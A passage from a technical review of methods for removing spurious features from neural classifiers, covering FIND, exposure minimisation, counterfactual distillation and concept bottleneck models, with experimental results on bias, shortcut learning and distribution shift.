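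For both results, the researchers compared the edited networks only with the originals, not with networks that had lost the same number of features at random. A network with 30 features and only 863 training posts might generalise better with fewer features, whichever ones are removed. The feasibility study makes this less likely, because the choice of features mattered a great deal there, but it did not test new sources.

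### Features that mix gender with the task

In the remaining experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias. They used the surgeons and nurses in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of short online biographies labelled by occupation. Because gender is unevenly spread across the two jobs, a network can use "she" as evidence for "nurse", and it then often misclassifies female surgeons and male nurses. Researchers still commonly test feature removal on profession and gender, for instance in *Aligned Training* (2026), whose benchmark adapts a method called SHIFT.

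The other task was to detect abusive messages, using a dataset in which networks tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. For both tasks the researchers measured bias by comparing error rates:

gap = |overall rate − rate for texts about men| + |overall rate − rate for texts about women|

They calculated this separately for false positives and false negatives. Workers were instructed not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class.

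| Task | Who chose the features | Features off | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | Crowd | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | One annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive messages | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive messages | Crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
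| Abusive messages | One annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

Switching off features by crowd vote reduced gender bias on the biographies but increased it on the abusive messages. In both tasks, some features responded to both gender and the subject. Word clouds for the biographies contained "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", and most workers reasonably judged them relevant to the job. Some word clouds for the abusive messages contained phrases that were both abusive and about women. These mixed features therefore stayed on after the vote. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not expect the rise in bias. One possible cause is that deleting other features gave the mixed ones more influence. In the earlier worked example, deleting the uninterpretable feature gave the background more influence in the same way.

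The single annotator followed a blunter rule and switched off every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word, even if it also detected abuse. This reduced both gaps in both tasks but lowered F1 on the abusive messages by 4 points. The rule requires hardly any understanding of the features, and a program with a list of gendered words could probably apply it, but someone must know beforehand that gender is the problem. These results therefore concern the removal of a property that people understand and reject. The crowd did worse than the fixed rule because it judged each feature as a whole.

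### When the word cloud is wrong, or there are too many

FIND was much less convincing on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. Features in these networks could be positive or negative, so the researchers made two word clouds for each feature, one for words that raised its activation and one for words that lowered it. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten best-rated features lowered F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The word clouds may have misled workers about the features.

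Redundancy could be another reason, since switching off any 20 of the 30 features lowered F1 by less than 4 points on the same reviews. The CoinRun agent had similar redundancy, as it could still detect buzzsaws after its buzzsaw feature was removed. When several features carry the same information, a person has to find and reject all of them to remove it.

The number of features is a more practical obstacle. Ten judgements on each of 30 features make 300 for one network. The smaller standard version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 768 features before its last layer and would require 7,680 judgements. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that people could judge larger components of such a model instead, but a larger component is more likely to do several jobs.

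Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the number of features before anyone inspected them. They retrained the last layer with a penalty that drives most of its weights to exactly zero. For a BERT model that judged whether film reviews were positive, accuracy fell from 91.51% to 90.37%, and the five features with the largest weights were enough to reach 90.37%. In the ordinary last layer, the five features with the largest weights alone reached only 53.10%, barely better than guessing. A person who inspected only the ordinary model's top features would have learned little about how it worked.

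Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the choices of image networks. Workers saw five features that a network used for an unnamed class, then guessed which of three pictures the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the reduced last layer and 36% with the ordinary one. Random guessing would give 33%. No person chose which features to remove, and the penalty that removed them took no account of their meaning. The experiment is still good evidence that a model with fewer features is easier to predict, which is part of what people need to work with it.

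Lertvittayakumjorn's thesis, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, presents this kind of debugging as one form of cooperation between people and models. In FIND, however, the cooperation was limited to workers answering isolated questions about word clouds, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone understood the edited network better or made better decisions with it.

### Approving answers instead of features

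People voting on word clouds can only catch problems that appear in the clouds. Suppose a company downloads an image classifier but cannot get its training data. Many of the horse photographs in that data carried a copyright tag, so the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse. The company's own photographs have no tags, and the network classifies them correctly, with explanations that point to the horses. The company sees no problem until someone gives the network a photograph of a cat with a copyright tag and it labels the cat a horse.

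Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, designed exposure minimisation for this situation. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. Their method looks for new weights θ that minimise

E[‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ_old)‖² + Ω(θ)]

where E is the average over the examples the user has approved. R is the explanation of an answer, a list of how much each part contributed. Ω measures how strongly the network could respond to changes in its input, including changes that never occur in the approved examples. Keeping the first term small preserves the approved explanations, and keeping the second small reduces every other sensitivity.

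Solving this for a whole network at once is impractical, so the researchers solved a simpler version one layer at a time. In the simplest case, the contribution of feature i through a unit j in the next layer is a·w·d, where a is the feature's activation, w is the weight between the two, and d is how much the output depends on unit j. For each weight, the problem becomes to minimise

E[a²d²](w − w_old)² + λE[d²]w²

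where λ sets how hard the method prunes. The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

w = w_old · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λE[d²])

If a and d are independent, E[d²] cancels. The method can then leave the weights alone and multiply the feature's activation by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

With λ = 1, a feature whose squared activation averages 9 keeps 90% of its strength, one that averages 0.1 keeps about 9%, and one that is never active on the approved examples keeps nothing.

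This final rule no longer uses the explanations. A person's approval only determines which examples enter the average. The rule does not depend on what a feature means, so it keeps an unreadable feature that is active on approved photographs and removes a readable one that is never active on them.

Units in real networks often serve both an approved purpose and a hidden one, so a second version of the method, PCA-EGEM, finds the directions along which activations vary most over the approved examples and applies the same scaling to those directions instead of to single units. In both versions, the user must choose how strongly to prune without seeing the hidden flaw. Linhardt and colleagues used the strongest setting that kept accuracy on held-out approved data within 5% of the original.

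### Flaws the user never saw

The researchers tested the method on flaws they knew about, without giving it any information about them. For the image tasks, they used at most 700 images per class, none with the artefact. They then tested each network on clean images and on copies with the artefact added to every class. The film-review test worked the same way, with a sentence as the artefact.

| Task | Artefact | Share of the affected class with it in training | Result of PCA-EGEM on altered data |
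|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three pixels in the corner of 8s | 70% | Almost removed a drop of about 30% |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch beside benign moles | 1.5% | Raised accuracy by over 10 points |
| Cartons against three similar classes | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Best method in two comparisons of three |
| Mountain bikes against tandems | Grey frame | 2.8% | No improvement, as with every other method |
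| Film reviews | Added closing sentence | 25% | Raised accuracy from 50% to 88.8% |

Accuracy on clean data stayed level for the skin lesions and fell by up to 4% for the digits. For the film reviews, the researchers had added "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in the training set. Pruning lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 90.1%. By the earlier calculation, the pruned network is more accurate overall than the unpruned one once about 6% of reviews contain the added sentence.

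The film-review flaw is also one that a person would struggle to guess. The network splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine", and it seems to have treated that piece as praise. When the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the flaw never developed.

Retraining the whole network on the clean images instead of switching off features barely changed accuracy on the altered skin lesion images. Training on examples that lack a feature is not enough to remove it from a network. Replacing only the last layer was also weaker on some tasks, perhaps because the coloured patches and the grey frame were clearest in early layers.

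It was easy to prune too much. On the digits, the 5% allowance lowered accuracy by about 4% on both clean and altered images, whereas allowing no loss would have removed the flaw without reducing accuracy. With as few as 25 approved images per class, the method still usually helped on altered images, but accuracy on clean images tended to fall because 25 images were too few to activate all the useful features. The simpler version, which scales single units, also lowered accuracy when the artefact was blur, a change of colour or a missing part of the digit, all of which affect many units at once. PCA-EGEM handled these artefacts.

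No person approved anything in these experiments. For most tasks, the researchers counted every correctly classified example that lacked the artefact as approved. A real user would have to look at up to 7,000 explanations for the ten digits, and Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that people may lose attention or misread them. The results therefore show what the method could achieve with a user who makes no mistakes, and are little evidence of how well people and models would work together.

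### What gets past each method

A test on photographs of celebrities was closer to real use, because the researchers did not choose a flaw in advance. They took a network that detected blond hair and simulated a user who approved 200 correct examples of each class. The simulated user approved an example if at least 75% of the relevance fell where the hair should be.

The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and PCA-EGEM weakened this effect. The network then identified more of the blond people who were men, had goatees or wore neckties, but fewer of those who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. Other clues, such as lipstick or heavy make-up, can help when the hair is hard to see, but the network would have needed them for few of the approved pictures. The method cannot distinguish a flaw from a useful fallback if neither appears in the approved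 examples.

FIND would probably handle several kinds of feature differently:

| Kind of feature | FIND | Exposure minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable, but active on approved examples | Usually switched off | Kept |
| Readable and irrelevant, and active on approved examples | Switched off | Kept |
| Readable and useful, but rarely active on approved examples | Kept | Weakened |
| Spurious, and absent from everything the person sees | Missed | Weakened |
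| Part useful and part spurious | Kept if the useful part stands out | PCA-EGEM may separate the parts |

Exposure minimisation therefore does not test the claim that unreadable features generalise badly. It would mostly keep the faint patterns that adversarial training removes, because they are active on ordinary photographs. A user would not notice these patterns from a heat map either, because it shows where in the picture the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Users would approve a network that used an invisible pattern across a bird's body as readily as one that used the beak.

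FIND is the more relevant method for that claim, but testing it would require splitting the results by why each feature failed the vote. Researchers could ask workers to mark word clouds that made no sense, switch off only the features behind them, and compare the effect with switching off an equal number of readable but irrelevant features. The published experiments do not do this.

### Judging pictures, inputs and descriptions

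Since 2025, researchers from the same Berlin group have moved away from pruning by approval. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) count exposure minimisation among the explanation-based methods that have "not yet fully delivered their potential". Müller and Montavon co-wrote both papers. One complaint in the 2025 paper is that heat maps can miss a network's sensitivity to colour or size, and cannot highlight something absent.

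Their alternative, counterfactual knowledge distillation, deletes no features and has people judge pictures instead of interpreting features. A program alters a photograph until the network changes its answer, and a teacher decides whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if the program turns a blond woman into a blond man and the network no longer answers "blond", the teacher rejects the new answer. The altered picture is then added to the training set with the label "blond", and the network is trained again.

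Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with four others on nine versions of five image datasets, most with only eight training images in each rare group. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine. But the teacher was an oracle, a second network trained on balanced data, so the comparison does not show how well the method would work with a human teacher.

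One of the other four methods does remove a known spurious feature from the network, by finding the corresponding direction in a layer's activations and cancelling it. This improved average accuracy across groups by 0.9 to 27.5 points on all nine versions, so removing a feature that people have already identified can work even with very little data. But the method needs labels showing which images contain the feature, and for several of the datasets Delzer and Bender could not obtain good enough labels automatically. They tested neither FIND nor exposure minimisation.

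*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes spurious patterns from the input instead. The method rewrites each input as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, such as edges at different angles, plus a remainder. A person can then subtract a spurious pattern before the network receives the input. This deals with the redundancy that weakens FIND, because a pattern that never enters the network cannot affect the output through another part of the network. The method applies only to patterns that someone has recognised as spurious.

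Inspecting features takes more labour now than it did with FIND. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Their *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, turned 768 activations into 6,144 features. Since nobody could inspect them all, their tool ranks features by how strongly they are associated with a chosen kind of error. Five doctoral students explored the classifier for half an hour each and generally liked the tool, but some complained of features they could not interpret. The students did not remove any features, so the study does not show whether removing any would have improved the classifier.

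People can also judge concepts that already have names. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students marked the spurious ones. A language model can also make these judgements. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes each of 4,096 components of CLIP, a network that relates images to text, with a handful of concepts. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each description related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set every component that scored 3 or more to zero to make the network more robust on Waterbirds. This again removes features for being irrelevant. A component whose description made no sense would probably score low and stay in the network, whereas FIND's rules would probably have removed it.

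## Image classifiers rebuilt on named concepts

The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* start by choosing a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", whereas with FIND people try to name the features that a network has already learned. The model scores an image on each concept and then predicts the label from those scores alone, so a feature that is not on the list should not be able to affect the answer.

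Building a bottleneck removes every feature that is not on the list of named concepts, including features that nobody can interpret and interpretable ones that nobody thought to include. This comes close to testing the strong hypothesis, but it cannot separate the effects of removing each kind of feature. People can also delete concepts from a finished bottleneck, but this does not test the hypothesis, because every concept on the list has a name and people delete the ones they judge irrelevant.

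### Scoring concepts before answering

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the prediction for an image x as

f(g(x))

where g turns the image into concept scores and f turns the scores into a label. Training needs images that people have marked with both the label and the concepts. In the "independent" version, f learns from the true concept values. In the "sequential" version, it learns from the scores that g produces. In the "joint" version, f and g train together to minimise

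label error + λ · concept error

A small λ lets the scores drift away from what their names mean if that improves the final answer.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for the sequential and joint bottlenecks and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The second was identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly, the joint bottleneck 80.1%, and the other two bottlenecks about 76%.

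Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help on in-distribution data. They assumed that the concepts are a noisy linear function of the input and that the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They then compared the excess error of an independent bottleneck with that of an ordinary model, meaning the error beyond what the best possible model would make. With enough training data, the ratio is at most

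((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and a concept variance one tenth of the label's, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the ordinary model's excess error. The calculation assumes that the list contains everything that matters, which is often false in practice.

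### Birds in the wrong places

Koh and colleagues tested the bottleneck models on out-of-distribution data by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background in training, and these were shuffled among the species for the test. Robins, for example, might all appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%.

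The likely reason is that many species share each concept. In the training images, the kind of place perfectly predicts a bird's species but is a poor predictor of whether it has black wings, because black-winged birds appear in many kinds of place. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the shift, and they would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

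The gain might also have come from the extra labels, since the bottlenecks learned from 112 attribute labels per image that the ordinary network never received. The researchers also trained a network that learned the attributes as a side task but could still use any other feature. On ordinary bird photographs, it was right 83.8% of the time, more often than any bottleneck. They did not report its accuracy on the shuffled backgrounds, so the experiment does not establish how much of the gain came from removing features.

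A bottleneck also lets people correct the model by overwriting a wrong concept score, after which the model recomputes its prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the recorded values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) made each correction update related concepts too, which improved accuracy on the bird photographs for the same number of corrections. Neither experiment involved a person making corrections, and real users would sometimes get the concepts wrong.

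### Converting a finished network

Few datasets have concept labels for every image. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoided the need for such labels by converting networks that other people had already trained.

The researchers first find a direction for each concept in the network's activations. For "stripes", they collect 50 images with stripes and 50 without, which need not come from the original training data. They pass these through the network and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The *concept vector* c is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. With CLIP, a network that relates images to text, they can use its encoding of the word "stripes" instead of collecting images.

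Next, they score a new image on each concept by projecting its activations f(x) onto the concept's vector:

score = ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the activations and the concept vector c, then adds the results. The denominator is the squared length of c. If the activations are (3, 4) and the concept vector is (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. The 4 has no effect on the score because the second entry of c is 0. If the second entry of every other concept vector is also 0, the bottleneck removes the information in the second activation.

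Finally, they train a linear layer to predict the label from the list of scores s. It minimises

E[loss(w·s + b, y)] + (λ / NK)(α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²)

for N concepts and K classes. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of their squares. With α = 0.99, nearly all of the penalty falls on the sizes, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of concepts for each class. In the skin-lesion model, for example, the largest weights for "malignant" belong to blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, all of which dermatologists also look for.

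Every step after the original network is linear, so the converted model is equivalent to that network with an ordinary final layer whose weights must be linear combinations of the concept vectors. If the list has as many linearly independent vectors as the activations have dimensions, the projection removes no information, whatever the concepts are called. High accuracy with a very long list is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are what the network needs.

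For short lists, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid. They freeze the concept part, then train a second linear layer r on the full activations to make up for its errors:

E[loss(w·s + b + r(f(x)), y)]

The hybrid restores all the features that the bottleneck removed, readable or not.

### What an incomplete list costs

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
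|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes of photograph | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff, objects in everyday scenes | 170 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions from another collection | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

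The CIFAR and bird scores are accuracies. Each skin-lesion score is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, and the COCO-Stuff score is mean average precision, which also measures ranking.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the large drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 to an incomplete list of concepts. General concepts such as "dog", "snow" and "stripes" cannot separate a hundred fairly similar classes, whereas dermatologists have already worked out which few signs matter when classifying a mole. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers used CLIP with 527 concepts related to the CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.600, which was still ten percentage points below the original model's.

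Using only the eight skin concepts lowered performance by 0.016 on HAM10000 and by 0.085 on ISIC, the second collection of lesions, even though the researchers trained a new final layer for ISIC. A list of concepts that is nearly complete for one set of images can therefore omit much of what matters in another. All of these losses came from deleting features that nobody had named, at least some of which were useful.

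### Deleting one concept that people know is wrong

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested whether deleting a concept could repair a model. They used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what appears alongside the main object. In one of ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while every test picture of a table contained a cat. They knew about the dogs, so they set the model's weight for "dog" to zero when predicting "table".

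Removing evidence for a class also lowers its total score, so the model may stop choosing it. To offset this, they multiplied each remaining positive weight by

1 + (sum of deleted weights) / (sum of remaining weights)

Suppose "table" has weights of 3 for dog, 2 for legs and 1 for wood. Deleting dog leaves a total of 3, so the other weights are doubled to 4 and 2, which restores the original total of 6.

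| Model | Unedited | Concept deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| Hybrid | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

The last column is an oracle comparison because fine-tuning trains the model further on images from the new conditions. Deletion and rescaling together achieved nearly half of fine-tuning's gain without any new images, but rescaling accounted for about two thirds of that improvement. The scores for individual scenarios are mostly multiples of 0.02, which suggests that they cover only the 50 or so test pictures of the affected class. Larger weights for "table" make the model predict "table" more often, which could raise its score on tables and lower it on other objects.

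The hybrid gained less because its second layer still receives the full activations. A person can delete "dog" from the concept part, but the second layer may keep using the dog to recognise a table.

### Thirty people choose what to delete

In practice, nobody tells the user which concept is spurious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested editing under this condition with 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, who each edited nine models. Each model sorted photographs into five classes, and one class had a flaw in its training pictures, such as a cat in every picture of a keyboard. The researchers showed the volunteers the ten concepts with the largest weights for that class and asked them to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation, suggesting that these could include concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class. The volunteers did not know what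 the flaw was and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per model in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class, in pictures without the misleading companion, changed as follows:

| Who or what chose | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.620 | 0.642 |
| Random choice from the same ten | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Volunteers | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Greedy search using test images | 0.740 | 0.766 |
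| Fine-tuning on test conditions | 0.824 | 0.856 |

The random control deleted as many concepts as the volunteers did and lowered accuracy slightly. The improvement therefore came from people's choices and not merely from having a smaller model. FIND's tests on new sources of text had no such control, so this is more convincing evidence that people can pick out harmful features.

Greedy search repeatedly deleted whichever concept raised test accuracy most, until it had deleted as many as the volunteer. It needed test images that a real user would not have, yet the volunteers achieved over 80% of its gain. Each of the 30 volunteers improved their nine models on average, but only 8 improved all nine. The benefit also varied between flaws. Accuracy on keyboards rose from 0.520 to 0.787, but accuracy on televisions, which had always appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 0.420 to 0.459.

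Accuracy across all five classes rose less than accuracy on the affected class, from about 80.3% to 82.2% on average over the nine scenarios. A 10-point gain on one class in five would raise overall accuracy by 2 points, almost exactly the rise observed, so the edits seem to have done little harm to the other four classes. The results do not include pictures that still had the misleading companion, such as keyboards with cats. Deleting "cat" probably lowered accuracy on those pictures.

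The task was also easier than real debugging in several ways. The volunteers understood machine learning, knew which class had a problem, and had only ten concepts to consider. The researchers had planted the flaws, most of which involved objects with obvious names. The study shows that people can quickly remove readable, irrelevant concepts from a short list. It did not test whether they can find a flaw that nobody suspects, or whether they work better with the edited model.

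The models here used concepts from CLIP. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the hybrid gained almost as much as the plain bottleneck, possibly because a fuller list of concepts left less for the second layer to learn.

### When deletion made things worse

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, a later study with six computer science graduate students, got a much less favourable result. It tested post-hoc bottlenecks on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which cats and dogs appeared indoors or outdoors. It also tested PIP-Net, which uses image patches as its concepts. The students marked concepts that seemed spurious, and the researchers deleted them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

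| | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| Deleted, then targeted retraining | 51.9 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net a little and hurt the post-hoc bottlenecks. The researchers suggest this is because the post-hoc models relied on only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. A model that has learned to tell birds apart by "beach" and "forest" may give little weight to beaks and feathers, and deleting the background concepts does not make it learn to use them. The results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for the post-hoc Waterbirds model after deletion.

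Ordinary retraining let the flaw return under other names. After the students had removed concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "lake", a retrained model used "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. Targeted retraining changes the data as well. It first measures how strongly the rejected concepts are active in each training image. A small classifier then learns to tell the real pairings of concepts and labels from randomly shuffled ones, and each image gets the weight

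u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the estimated probability that its pairing came from the shuffled set. A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so it might have η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. A waterbird on grass might have η = 0.8 and a weight of 4. The method also mixes pictures of rejected concepts into the typical images, so that those concepts become less reliable as clues.

The two students who examined each model also disagreed about what to delete. For the post-hoc bottlenecks, their average agreement was only 51% on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift, compared with 98% and 82% for PIP-Net's picture patches. An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, deleted more concepts than the students, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5% before retraining. Recognising irrelevant concepts is therefore not enough, because the model also needs something better to use in their place.

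### What the scores can carry besides their names

Deleting a concept may also fail because other concepts carry the same information, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a model scores a gull 0.93 for "long beak" at sea and 0.88 over land. Both scores mean yes, but a final layer can learn to use the small difference to infer the background. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces the problem to "soft" scores like these, which keep some of the structure of the original image. "Hard" scores, which the model rounds to yes or no, would be the same in both cases.

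*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the hard concept values, ĉ the soft scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about the label. If the yes-or-no answers leave two equally likely species, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. If the soft scores reduce it to 0.4 bits, the leakage is 0.6 bits. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates this sort of leakage, where a score reveals too much about the label, from leakage between concepts, where a score for one concept reveals something about another.

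Post-hoc bottlenecks are especially prone to leakage between concepts. Unless the vectors for "dog" and "sofa" are exactly perpendicular, a dog in the picture changes the score for "sofa", so setting the weight of "dog" to zero removes only part of the dog's influence.

A model can score concepts accurately and still leak, so researchers have devised direct tests for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends a test that measures how well the label can be predicted using only the scores of concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer match, then retrains each model. A model that still classifies well must be passing other information through its concept scores. The paper reports strong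 leakage in a bottleneck that learns without concept labels and uses continuous scores, and no sign of it in its own model.

A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one, but only because that design predicts the label from the image rather than from the named concepts.

Leakage weakens both halves of the proposal. Unreadable features can survive inside readable ones, and people who correct the model's concepts may make its predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues replaced the X-ray concept scores in a joint model with a small λ with the true values, the model's error rose slightly, because the scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

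The obvious remedy for leakage is to use hard scores, but this can reduce accuracy if the concept list is incomplete, since leaked information may be compensating for the missing concepts. A bottleneck can therefore be accurate because its concepts are sufficient or because they leak, and a user cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

### Sending the edit back to the original network

Researchers can edit a bottleneck and use it to retrain the original network, instead of replacing the network with the less accurate bottleneck. *Intervening in Black Box*, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, describes such a method. They pick out the classes that a network often confuses and train a bottleneck to imitate the network's answers on them. A program then finds the concepts that did most to lower the score of the right class or raise the score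 of a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero. Finally, they briefly train the original network to match the edited bottleneck on those classes.

One network misclassified an image of sword lilies as bougainvillea, partly because of a concept describing a prominent spike in the centre of the flower. After an edit, the network relied less on that concept and classified the image correctly. Across five datasets, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.64 percentage points, from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10, and each of the three main networks gained about one point on average.

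Some of these gains seem to come from the extra round of training rather than from removing the right concepts. As a control, the researchers deleted randomly chosen concepts for two networks on three datasets, and accuracy still rose above the original in all six cases. The average gain was about 0.3 points with random deletion and 0.7 with their method.

The method deleted concepts without a person choosing them. Thirty paid volunteers without expert knowledge rated the deleted concepts afterwards, and tended to see them as cues shared by the classes the model confused. The method thus removed features that people could interpret, because those features caused errors. Xiong and colleagues tested it only on data from the same source as the training data, so their results do not show whether such edits help when the data shifts.

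### Concepts from the medical literature

Evidence is mixed on whether bottlenecks stay more accurate under new conditions. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compared post-hoc bottlenecks with an ordinary linear layer on the same features. On Waterbirds, both averaged over 97% accuracy in the original conditions, but after the shift the bottleneck fell to 32% and the ordinary layer to 54%. The bottleneck was also less accurate on corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from other hospitals. On MetaShift it was more accurate, at 84% against 80%.

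Choi and colleagues say that one cause of failure is an incomplete list, which may lack the concepts that connect old and new conditions. They also tried concept vectors that a program learned from the data to maximise accuracy, without starting from names. After the shifts, these vectors gave higher accuracy than the general list of named concepts on all five datasets, the opposite of what the strong hypothesis predicts.

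The best results for named concepts come from medicine, where experts have written down what to look for. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built bottlenecks for chest X-rays and skin lesions. A language model searched medical documents and turned what it found into 150 questions for each type of image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" For the X-rays, another language model read hospital reports and recorded which answers they implied, and a small classifier for each question learned from these records. The final layer combined the answers, with a penalty for weights that went against medical knowledge:

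(1/NK) · ‖tanh(W) − W_prior‖₁

W holds the weights for N concepts and K classes, and tanh maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. W_prior contains +1 where a language model judged that the concept counts for the diagnosis, and −1 where it judged that the concept counts against it.

The researchers tested the models on ten *confounded* datasets, in which an irrelevant property predicts the diagnosis in the training data. In one, the positive training images came from one sex and the negative images from the other, so a model could fit the labels almost entirely from the patient's sex. The test set reversed the pairing. Other datasets used age, race or hospital in the same way. Random guessing would score 50%.

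| Images | Model | In-distribution | After the reversal | Unconfounded datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Fine-tuned network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| Chest X-rays | Medical bottleneck | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin lesions | Fine-tuned network | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Skin lesions | Medical bottleneck | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

After the reversal, the bottleneck was 42 points more accurate on X-rays and 23 points more accurate on skin lesions. By the calculation used earlier, it is more accurate overall once about 14% of X-rays, or 30% of skin images, come from the reversed conditions. A complete reversal is an extreme shift, though, and unlikely in a real hospital. On unconfounded skin images, the bottleneck was 6 points less accurate.

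Its accuracy after the reversal was still poor in some cases. It scored 38.8% on X-rays confounded by age, worse than guessing, so its concept scores must have carried information about age. Some signs of disease are presumably more common in older patients, and leakage could also have contributed.

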